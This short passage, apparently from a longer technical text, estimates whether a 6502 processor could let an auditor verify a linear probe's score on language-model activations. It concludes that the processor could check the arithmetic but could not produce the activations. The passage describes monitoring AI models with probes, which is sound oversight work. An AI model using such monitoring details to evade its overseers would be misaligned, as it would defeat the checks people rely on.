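An old processor could apply a linear probe, but it would be far too slow to run the model. A 6502 can perform very roughly a thousand multiplications a second, so it would need about four seconds to apply the probe to an activation with 4,096 entries, and about 25 minutes to do so for one activation from each of the 371 dialogues. At 16-bit precision, an activation and the probe's weights would both fit in its 64 kilobytes of memory. Producing the 371 activations with a model of 8 billion parameters would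 take the same processor tens of thousands of years, even if it could hold the model's weights. The auditor could therefore trust the arithmetic that turned an activation into a score of 1.4, but would still have to get the activation from a modern chip.
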